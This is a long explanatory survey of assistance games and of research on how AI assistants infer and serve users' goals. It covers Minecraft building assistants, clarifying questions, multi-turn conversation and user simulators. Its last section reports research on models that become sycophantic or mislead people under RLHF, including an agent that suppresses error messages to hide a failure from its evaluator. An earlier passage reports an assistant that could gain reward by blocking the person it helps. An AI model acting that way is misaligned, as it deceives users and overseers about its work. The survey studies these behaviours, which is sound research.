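The game is played on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each position is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. On each turn, the person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. The person sees the target house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees only the grid and the person's actions, and the two can't talk.

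The blueprint is θ. Laidlaw and colleagues took their blueprints from a dataset of houses that people had built however they liked, and kept some for testing. About 10^400 blueprints are possible. The reward depends on the edit distance, the smallest number of place and break actions needed to turn the current grid into the blueprint. Either player's action earns 1 point if it shortens this distance by one and loses 1 point if it lengthens it by one.

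The researchers wanted a game in which some kinds of help require more knowledge than others. An assistant can dig a foundation knowing very little about the house, much as Shah's robot can make a pie crust before it knows the filling. The final decorations, however, depend on the blueprint. Both players also had unlimited blocks, so the assistant couldn't help just by fetching materials.

### Why PPO barely helped

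PPO easily learned to build a house when the network could see the blueprint. To train an assistant, the researchers paired it with a simulated person, a network trained to imitate real builders. Alone, the simulated person placed or broke about 200 blocks per game and completed 71% of the house. An assistant trained by recurrent PPO contributed nothing, and the simulated person still took 203 actions.

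Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy for PPO to learn from. The reward depends partly on the simulated person's actions, which the assistant can influence only indirectly, and even a sensible guess loses a point if it is wrong. Early in training, most of the blocks an assistant places or breaks are mistakes, so it most easily learns to leave the blocks alone.

The assistant did slightly better after three changes, which removed the network's memory, rewarded only the assistant's own actions, and added a training signal for choosing the right kind of block. It then built about 7% of the house, and the simulated person's actions fell to 191. But the researchers warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions is no longer playing an assistance game. It could gain reward by preventing the person from building, so that it could do the work itself.

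### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. AlphaZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves, mostly promising ones. The search requires the result of each move and the reward it brings. A Minecraft assistant has neither, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the blueprint, which the assistant can't see.

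AssistanceZero fills these gaps with predictions. A single recurrent network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

- The action head gives a probability to each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head predicts which kind of block, if any, belongs at each position in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

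The goal head gives ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers in all, so it doesn't have to list 10^400 houses. These probabilities can't express that two walls will probably match. But the edit distance is a sum over positions, so the expected reward for placing a block depends only on the probabilities at that position. If the goal head gives 70% to stone and 30% to empty space, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average.

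To choose an action, the search repeats four steps:

1. It picks an assistant action, favoring actions that have high estimated reward, that the action head rates highly, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It samples a response from the human-action head, works out the new grid and estimates the reward using the goal head.
3. It continues in this way until it reaches a history it hasn't visited before, then runs the network on that history.
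4. It uses the new value estimate to update its estimates for every action along the path.

The assistant favors the actions the search tried most often. Each decision used 100 search simulations in training and 20 in testing, about as many as an older graphics card could run in real time.

The person's simulated actions become part of the history, so the network revises its goal predictions during the search. The assistant can therefore plan for knowing more later, which the separate control module in the pie example could not do.

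Training adjusts the action head toward the search's choices, the value head toward the reward the players later earned, and the human-action head toward what the simulated person did. The goal head trains on the true blueprint, which the researchers know because they picked it. It tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so they added a penalty for drifting from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, and without the network's memory, it built none of it.

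The main test paired AssistanceZero's assistant with the same simulated person that PPO had failed to help. The assistant built 27% of the house, the person's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair completed 80% of the house. The assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off search after training and used the action head alone, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during the test.

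The researchers also tried adding a goal-prediction head to PPO, but this didn't improve on their best PPO assistant. This suggests that predicting the goal helps only when the algorithm also plans with the predictions. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since under the listed settings AssistanceZero trains for about 8.2 million time steps and PPO for about 4.9 million.

### A model of the builder

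To get a realistic human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games played by five people. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player acted as the assistant. They then compared eight human models. Two had learned only to maximize reward, three imitated the recordings, and three used piKL, which runs a tree search for high-reward actions but starts from the imitation network's probabilities, so the search mostly explores actions a person might take.

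The table shows four of these models. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to what real people did when building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

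The models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted them badly. The imitation model predicted people best but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulated. Adding planning to the imitation model brought it close to human speed with little loss of accuracy.

The researchers trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Training with imitation and planning generally produced the best assistants, and the reward-only models produced the worst. This supports the earlier finding from *Overcooked* that an agent trained with an unrealistic partner adapts poorly to other partners.

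The remaining experiments used the human model in the table's fourth row. Alone, it took 245 actions and completed 90% of the house. With an AssistanceZero assistant, it took 179 actions, and the pair completed about 93%.

### Tests with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with one trained roughly the way chatbots are before RLHF. As a stand-in for pretraining, they used the imitation model to generate 10,000 games, removed the blueprints, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. They then fine-tuned it to copy the experienced player who had acted as the assistant, and tried 540 combinations of settings to find the best result. The fine-tuned assistant built about 3% of the house and saved the simulated person about four actions.

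Sixteen people took part in the final study. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with a human expert. The order of the four conditions varied so that practice wouldn't favor any of them, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. None of the assistants, including the human, had seen the houses before.

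Participants rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. The sample is small, but the gap between the two AI assistants is much larger than the ratings' uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4 points either way.

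Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In a video from Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. When the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps break the rest. It had learned to treat a broken block as evidence about the blueprint, without being programmed to. Gensyn has since adopted the method for an open-source Minecraft demo with the same setup, described in *Introducing BlockAssist*.

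### The missing comparison with RLHF

The study had no RLHF baseline, so it can't show that assistance games work better than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent, but in this game a person also acts. RLHF compares single responses, and the equivalent here would be comparing single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. They add that for language models, supervised fine-tuning alone often performs almost as well as RLHF.

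Single actions are hard to judge, but Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of behavior, and annotators could probably judge a minute of building in the same way. The point about fine-tuning is weaker here because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to copy.

AssistanceZero also had advantages that few real tasks would offer: it practiced for millions of steps with a simulated person who was always available and a reward that a computer could calculate exactly. The gap between the two AI assistants therefore reflects these advantages as well as the choice of an assistance game. The researchers hope to extend the approach to language models and expect it to reduce incentives for deception, but they tested neither in this experiment.

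The study shows that an assistance game can be workable even with a very large number of possible goals, which answers part of Shah's objection about huge spaces of reward functions. But this result depends on the goal head being able to predict a blueprint one position at a time, and nobody knows how to divide up what a chatbot's user wants as neatly.

### Separation within a policy

Laidlaw and colleagues designed AssistanceZero to separate predicting the goal from choosing actions, because PPO had to learn both from the same noisy reward. RLHF also separates the two, but it does them in successive phases.

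AssistanceZero trains the goal head and the action head together in one network, each with its own loss. Training ends before the assistant works with a real person, as in RLHF, but the assistant keeps learning about that person's goal. Each block the person places or breaks changes the network's predictions about the house, and the assistant can use the new predictions to choose its next action.

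The goal head also differs from an RLHF reward model in that it learns to infer from people's actions what they are building. Its predictions can therefore differ from person to person, whereas a reward model applies the same standard to every user.

### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close its assistant is to optimal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* provides guarantees for a much simpler game with one exchange per round. The players repeat this game for T rounds, and each round has its own θ and a reward between 0 and 1.

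Even this game has too many policies to check one by one. With ten values of θ and five actions for each player, there are 5^10 human policies and 5^5 assistant policies, or about 31 billion pairs. The researchers simplify the problem by noticing that an assistant's policy fixes a response to every human action, so the person only has to choose the action that gives the best result for the current θ.

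Suppose a drinks machine has a few unlabeled buttons, and we have to decide which drink each one should give. The second drink helps everyone who dislikes the first, but the third helps only people who dislike both. Functions with diminishing returns like this are called submodular, and efficient algorithms can reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomized algorithms could quickly solve many problems that most computer scientists believe are hard.

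The players also have to settle on the same menu without a central planner. In the proposed method, the person's algorithm calculates a good menu from past preferences, acts as if the assistant were using it, and rarely changes it. The assistant learns by trial and error how to respond to each human action, and adapts quickly when the menu changes.

The players' total shortfall over T rounds, measured against 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, then grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall averages about 0.1 points per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million. If the players agree in advance on a code for announcing new menus, it grows roughly as √T, which averages 0.01 points per round after 10,000 rounds.

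These results need strong assumptions. The actions and possible wants must form a finite list, and the running time grows with its length, so 10^400 blueprints would be far too many. The person's wants can change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. The assistant sees the reward after every round, which the 2016 definition rules out. The person also has to follow a prescribed algorithm, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out that nobody can program the human. Long interactions in which θ stays the same, such as building a house or baking a pie, remain an open problem.

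### Settling the goal in one move

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies games in which the robot can learn everything it needs to know from a single human action. In the paper's example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot does. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

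Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone. Someone who wants A always starts at the side, while someone who wants B starts at the side half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

When b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot still expects B and puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B. Nothing the person can do will lead to A.

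The solution is for the person to act as a teacher and for the robot to interpret the action as teaching, which researchers call pragmatic-pedagogic. A person who wants B can start on top, which only makes sense for B. The robot can then infer from a block at the side that the person wants A. Both players reach this understanding by reasoning one step further about each other. The person loses nothing by starting on top, because either position is a correct start for B.

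Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game if each goal has best signals that no other goal shares and sending them does not reduce the reward. Computation time grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

Few realistic games meet these conditions. In the office-supplies game, the person with θ = 0.49 had to give up 0.02 points to signal indifference. The first condition also requires at least as many human actions as goals, but Minecraft has about 20,000 actions for 10^400 blueprints. The proof assumes a known list of goals and a perfectly rational person. The researchers tested the method only on the block-building example.

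The robot's performance also depends on whether the person is teaching. Suppose b is 0.2. A robot that takes actions literally earns 1.6 points on average in either case. A pragmatic robot earns 2 points when the person teaches, because it always builds the right shape, but averages only 1.2 when the person acts as if alone, because it misreads half of the people who want B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot at least gives people a way to get either shape, though this is an advantage only for people who know the convention.

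### Goals in ordinary language

These methods all need the designer to specify the possible goals in advance, as a list or in a fixed format such as a grid of blocks. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces θ with a changing set of goals written in ordinary language. Someone shopping for a cake might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". After each round of conversation, the method prompts a language model to propose new goals, drop unlikely ones and rank the rest. It then uses the ranking in another prompt to choose whether to act or keep talking.

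A test on 30 multiple-choice questions shows that ranking goals is easier than thinking of them. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, comparing them in pairs found it every time, while directly asking a model for the most likely one worked about 60% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as without any goal tracking. In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the method matched or beat simpler assistants at a slightly higher cost. Language models simulated the users and did most of the scoring, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal.

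*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only text that a language model can easily predict, which leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. The assistant doesn't infer goals. The pretrained assistant in Minecraft followed a similar rule, building only when it was confident about the person's next action, and it saved just 5 actions out of 245. Such a rule may do better in programming, where much of the work is routine.

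## Clarifying questions and continuing inference in language models

A chatbot trained with RLHF can ask its user a question, which the baking robot's control module could not do. How much the chatbot loses therefore depends on whether it asks when a request is unclear and how well it uses what the user tells it later, both of which researchers can measure.

### Why an answer beats a question

Some researchers think the way companies collect preference data discourages models from asking clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that annotators usually see a conversation and rank candidates for the next reply. Annotators can judge a complete answer immediately, but the benefit of a question comes only after the user has replied and the assistant has responded, which the annotators don't see.

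Suppose five people ask who won the last football championship. Three mean soccer and two mean American football. The assistant can name the soccer champion or ask which sport they mean. If these five were also the annotators, the three soccer fans would prefer the direct answer, which is right and saves them a message, and the other two would prefer the clarifying question. The direct answer would win 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula would give it a score about 0.4 higher. But the clarifying question would have led all five people to the right answer, while the direct answer helps only three. Real annotators mostly judge prompts that other people wrote, and if they all assume the writer meant soccer, they will always prefer the direct answer.

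In principle, a company could fix this while still optimizing one reply at a time, by including the expected result of the rest of the conversation in the score for a clarifying question. A policy that maximized this score would ask whenever asking was worthwhile. But it is hard to get such a score from people who see only the next reply.

### Questions before and after preference training

Zhang, Knox and Choi offered their explanation as speculation, but an earlier experiment provides some evidence for it. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues studied "grounding acts", which people use to check that they understand each other, by counting clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I see". They took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each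 message by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, GPT-3.5 wrote its own from the same conversation history, and GPT-4 labeled the grounding acts in both.

GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than human messages to contain a grounding act, such as a request for clarification. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for the model. Emotional supporters asked for it in 3.1% of their messages, and the model never did in that setting.

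To look for the cause, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral 7B, and saved ten versions during supervised fine-tuning and ten during preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on how closely the timing of the model's grounding acts matched people's, but the match got worse for all three kinds of act during preference training. In other models, trained on comparisons made by people, agreement with human timing also fell, by 39% after PPO and by 42.5% after DPO.

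The frequency of grounding acts changed much less, falling by 7% after PPO and 12% after DPO. In the Mistral model, follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16%, but acknowledgments became more common, and clarifying questions stayed below 1%. Preference training therefore seems to have affected when these models checked their understanding more than how often they did so.

In the comparisons used to train the Mistral model, the preferred responses were also less likely to contain a question than the rejected ones (13.8% versus 18.4%). This fits the explanation about annotators, but a language model made those judgments, so it is direct evidence only about AI judges. The rejected responses may also have had other faults.

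Shaikh and colleagues then prompted GPT-3.5 to ask questions and acknowledge what people said. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, compared with 28% for human supporters. It asked few clarifying questions, and their timing matched that of the human ones slightly less well than chance.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

An assistant can also learn what someone wants without asking, if the person adds details as the conversation goes on. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one math problem, the first message asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, revealing at most one piece per message and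 choosing the piece that best fit the conversation so far.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. On average, the models did 39% worse when the instruction arrived in pieces over the conversation than when they received it all at once, even though one correct attempt at any point was enough on tasks with a right answer. When the pieces arrived together as a bulleted list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

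The models could often still do the tasks. Scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. They tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and stick to it as new information came in. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before replying, did no better. We would expect these faults from training on single replies, but the experiment didn't compare models before and after RLHF, so it can't show that RLHF caused them.

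Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Laban suspected that users who change their minds would cause bigger losses.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested this in July on models including GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took problems from existing benchmarks and invented earlier requests that could have led up to them. A user who wants a restaurant in Brooklyn might first ask for one in New York. The last message always completes the original problem, so the benchmark's own checker can score the result.

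The table gives GPT 5.5's scores. Each kind of change happened twice in a conversation, so the last row has six changes.

| How the request arrived | Math | Database queries | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details added gradually | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details changed | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Switched from a related task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
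| All three kinds of change | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Revealing details gradually made little difference in math but a large difference in search. Switching tasks did the most damage in math and database queries. There were only 50 software problems and 100 each for search and databases, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Some older models scored zero on software with all three kinds of change. GPT 5.1, for example, easily used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching through files.

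The researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request after each turn of the math task, to find out whether the models misunderstood the user or failed to act on what they understood. It was right 98% of the time when the user had added two details and 82% when the user had switched tasks twice. In another test, GPT 5.5 received a correct summary of the request at every turn of the database task. This raised its score after task switches from 65% to 75%, but it scored 80% when the request arrived all at once. An assistant can therefore have the right belief about what the user wants and still act on it badly.

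Systems that look up documents before answering can also fail when a question arrives in pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that some miss the relevant evidence, while others find it but don't combine it into a correct answer.

Tack and colleagues' simulated users mostly followed a fixed script, so an assistant gained no information by asking questions. The test measures how well models keep track of a request, and provides little evidence about whether they ask questions. The leading companies have also released newer models since July.

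### Asking too little and asking badly

Models often fail to ask clarifying questions even when they can recognize that a request is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognize an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but didn't point out the ambiguity when simply answering. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews similar findings, including a benchmark on which ten models asked too few questions, a problem that got worse as the conversation went on. On another benchmark, agents that lacked information needed to use a software tool tended to make it up.

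Asking more clarifying questions doesn't necessarily help. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compared several strategies in conversations with a simulated user. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, a clarification strategy cut wrong assumptions from an average of 0.81 to 0.28, but accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8% and conversations became more than twice as long. The assistant asked an average of 1.8 repeated questions and 0.9 irrelevant ones.

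Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, report that models often ask for clarification when the request is already clear. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) adds that without a training signal for reducing uncertainty, models favor generic, safe questions that yield little information. The problem is therefore poor judgment about when to ask and what to ask, more than a shortage of questions. Engineers can't fix that by rewarding every question equally.

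### Judging a reply by what follows

The most direct fix is to show annotators what happens after the assistant asks a question. Zhang, Knox and Choi propose that each annotator answer the clarifying question, see the assistant's next reply and judge whether it gives them what they wanted. In the football example, the question now scores 5 out of 5 and the direct answer 3 out of 5. Ties go to the direct answer, so the assistant isn't rewarded for asking when everyone means the same thing. The scheme also counts each annotator's interpretation separately, instead of recording only the majority's choice.

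The researchers used simulated users in place of annotators. Each simulated user had an expected answer and replied to questions accordingly. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 questions, about 60% of them ambiguous. Compared with training on ordinary preference labels, the new labels improved F1, a measure of how well the assistant's answers matched the ones users expected, by 4% to 5%. Accuracy in deciding whether to ask improved by 3%. These are modest gains on short factual questions, and the scheme looks only one question ahead.

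Shani and colleagues extended the idea to whole conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024). A judge picks the better of two complete conversations, and training uses that verdict to improve all the replies that led to it. In simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, this method did better than versions of RLHF that compared single turns. In another setting with an explicit reward, it matched reinforcement learning that used the reward directly. However, one verdict on a long conversation gives little information about which reply made the difference.

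*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of each reply from simulations of the next few turns, in which a language model plays a user with a particular goal. The score combines success at the task with a penalty for length and a judge's rating of how interactive the assistant was. On tasks such as writing a document together, the trained models performed 18.5% better on average than the models they were compared with. In a study with 201 people, users were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. This is stronger evidence than the other two experiments because real people used the assistant.

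### Simulated users as judges

CollabLLM depends on a user simulator, but language models that are only prompted to act like users tend to be unrealistic. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Before each message, their simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and whether the user would criticize the reply, praise it or do neither. Real users often don't express these reactions. In the training data, they criticized the assistant in 14% of their later messages and praised it in about 1%.

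The researchers measured realism partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts what real users wrote. A 27-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 15.3 when it was only told to play a user, and 3.1 after training with the private assessments. Most of this gain came from training on real messages, since a simulator trained without the assessments reached 3.3. That simulator was slightly better at predicting when users would complain, but it couldn't provide ratings.

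The trained simulator's ratings correlated with the reference ratings at 0.45, compared with 0.42 for the untrained simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the reference ratings after reading the conversations, so the correlation measures agreement with another model's reading of users. The trained simulator's ratings also agreed better with human judgments than those of untrained simulators of the same size. When Naous and colleagues used its ratings as the reward for training an assistant, the assistant did about as well as one trained with a separate judge, using less than half the computation.

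This method makes training on long conversations cheaper, but the reward is the simulated user's satisfaction. The researchers deliberately limited the private thoughts to things a user could notice, such as a missing part of the answer or the wrong format. If the assistant writes code with a bug the user wouldn't spot, the rating can still be a 5.

### An assistance game for chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues propose, but have not tried, a method for language models that avoids this. The user and the assistant take turns sending messages until the user ends the conversation. The reward parameters θ are a description of a task, drawn from a large collection. A language model, perhaps trained further on real chats, reads the description and plays the user, while the assistant sees only the messages. At the end, another model that has also read the description judges whether the assistant completed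 the task.

For programming, θ could instead be a set of tests, some hidden even from the simulated user. The assistant would then gain by fixing bugs the user would never notice, and by asking about an unclear requirement if the answer was likely to change the code.

The recipe would work only if the simulated user were vague in the way people are. If it copied the whole description into its first message, the assistant would have nothing to ask about. The collection of tasks matters too, because it acts as the prior. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the assistant to ask more questions when tasks are too complex to describe in one or two messages.

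The judge in this recipe is similar to a reward model, and engineers also train it first, but it has information about what the particular user wants. The recipe therefore leaves the assistant to infer those wants during the conversation, but it still separates learning to recognize a completed task from learning to complete one. If the judge consistently overrates confident writing, for example, the assistant will learn to write confidently, just as it would with a reward model.

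Ma and colleagues define an "open-universe" assistance game in which θ can change during a conversation and the reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies. Their method involves no training. It scores sets of goals by their record in pairwise comparisons, so a set with 8 points for wins and 2 for losses gets 0.8. The assistant acts on sets that score high enough with little uncertainty, and it can ask the user about the others.

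### Helping without inferring the goal

The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, completes only predictable text. Its training method, Empower, is meant to leave the user with as many useful choices as possible without asking what they want.

The method takes code someone has written and finds the longest continuation from a given point whose probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. The assistant then trains on that continuation. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. The first three together have a probability of about 81%, and adding the fourth reduces it to about 49%, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

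Eighteen people tried Empower and an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens on short Python problems, without knowing which was which. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more, a result with about a 1.5% probability if people had no real preference. They accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. Eleven of the 18 found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

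The study suggests that programmers like an assistant that stops before it has to guess. It didn't include an assistant that asked questions or inferred the programmer's goal, so we can't tell how much more Empower would have helped if it had done either. All the problems were programming exercises, and real projects may have more or fewer predictable stretches.

### Which of these are assistance games

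The definition requires a reward that depends on something the user knows and the assistant doesn't. Whether a method takes later turns into account also matters, because the assistant gains nothing from asking if it doesn't. The table compares the methods above on both points, along with GTAlign, which trains a model to write out a payoff table before it replies.

| Method | What the reward depends on | Is it an assistance game? |
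|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Knox and Choi | Whether each user gets the answer they expected | Yes, with at most one question |
| Shani and colleagues | A judge's choice between conversations | Only if the judge knows what the user wants |
| CollabLLM | The user's goal, length and interactivity | Nearly |
| Naous and colleagues | The simulated user's ratings | It resembles one |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | A hidden task description or tests | Yes |
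| Ma and colleagues | The user's current goals | Yes, if θ can change |
| Empower | How predictable the text is | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Separate payoffs for user and model | No |

CollabLLM falls slightly short of an assistance game because it rewards interactivity for its own sake. In an assistance game, a question is worth asking only if it improves the outcome enough to justify the burden on the user. A judge that gives interactive assistants higher scores may reward a question that isn't worth the user's time.

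Naous and colleagues' method is structured like an assistance game, with a user whose thoughts the assistant can't see and a conversation that lasts several turns. But it rewards the user's opinion of the help, which matches the game's shared reward only when users can tell how well the assistant has served them. The method is a practical way to play an assistance game when users can judge this, but otherwise it has the same weakness as RLHF, with a simulated user in place of the annotator.

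*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games in which empowerment stands in for the user's reward. This is a reasonable motivation for the method, but the empowerment objective doesn't depend on what the particular user wants. The assistant therefore has no θ to learn about, and nothing the user does can change its goal.

GTAlign uses game theory but is the furthest from the definition of an assistance game, which requires the user and model to have the same payoff. Its user and model have different payoffs, and the model's includes the length of its response. Training also discourages the model from assigning the same payoff to both sides. Changing the payoffs can change whether the model asks a clarifying question. In one example, it switched from asking to answering directly when the user had to pay for each token.

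Methods that do qualify as assistance games train the assistant to find a best response to a simulated user. The assistant may therefore do badly with people who are vaguer, less patient or more changeable than the simulated user. Only CollabLLM, GTAlign and Empower have results from real users, and none of the three is strictly an assistance game.

### Memory between conversations

Companies normally fix a chatbot's weights before it talks to a user, so it learns about that user from the text in front of it, which grows with each message. A model with fixed weights can still keep making inferences about the user during a conversation, as the Minecraft assistant did. But models don't always make full use of the text. When Laban and colleagues had the simulated user repeat all the earlier details in every message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59% to 65%. A single summary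 at the end raised it to 77%, but a real user wouldn't know which message would be the last. With the full instruction, GPT-4o scored 93%.

A new conversation starts without that text. Products such as ChatGPT can store notes about a user and add them to later prompts, and Ma and colleagues mention a research system that summarizes a programmer's preferences across sessions. In assistance-game terms, the notes give the assistant a more accurate prior. A note that a user is vegan will still be useful next month, but a note that they wanted a restaurant in Brooklyn probably won't be. Notes also tend to record conclusions without the evidence for them. "Prefers short answers" might come from dozens of conversations or from one rushed morning, and the assistant should trust it much more in the first case.

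Notes do not change the policy or the reward model. If a user keeps correcting the same misunderstanding, the assistant may remember the correction for that user but keep making the mistake with everyone else until the company retrains it. Such corrections are common. Naous and colleagues cite an analysis in which users pushed back against 44% of an assistant's outputs. A company can collect these reactions and train on them later, an alternation between learning and acting that Shah and colleagues called interactive reward learning.

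Training that ends with the conversation also gives the assistant no reason to learn things that will only be useful later. Suppose asking a user how they like their code organized subtracts 1 point because it interrupts them, and the answer adds 0.2 points to this conversation and to each of the next 19. Asking gains 3 points over all 20 conversations, but it loses 0.8 points in the first, so an assistant trained to maximize the reward from a single conversation wouldn't ask. All the multi-turn methods above, including the recipe that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, stop at the end of one conversation. To make such a question worthwhile, training would have to treat a user's successive conversations as one long game, with a simulator that plays the same person throughout.

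## Sycophancy, deception and manipulation

RLHF trains a model to write responses that people approve of, but people sometimes approve of responses that are bad for them. A model can win approval by hiding a failure, arguing persuasively for a wrong answer, or being sycophantic, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Some researchers hope that assistance games would remove the incentive to do these things, because the reward in such a game depends on what the person wants rather than on what they think of the assistant.

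### How approval comes apart from benefit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. The true reward is what developers want, such as a program that works. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time to check the program. The training reward is an approximation of that verdict, usually from a reward model. RLHF raises the training reward, and if the reward model has learned to overlook the errors people overlook, the human reward can rise too while the true reward does not change. Developers who read the responses may then think the model has improved, because they overlook the same errors.

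A slight bias among annotators can make a model agree with users much more often. Suppose that 55% of the time, annotators prefer a response that agrees with the user over an otherwise equally good one that doesn't. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement then adds 0.2 to a response's reward. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales. With β at 0.05, the extra 0.2 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^4, or about 55. A model that agreed with users half the time before training would agree 98% of the time afterward.

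Real training usually stops short of this optimum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the same idealized case, with unlimited comparisons and exact optimization. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that the direction of the drift depends on the covariance, over the original model's responses, between agreeing with the user and earning a high reward. Optimization makes agreement more common if responses that agree tend to score higher, and less common if annotators mark down flattery.

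### Judges who see only part of the work

Annotators can also be wrong because they don't see everything an assistant did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that installs two pieces of software while an evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors.

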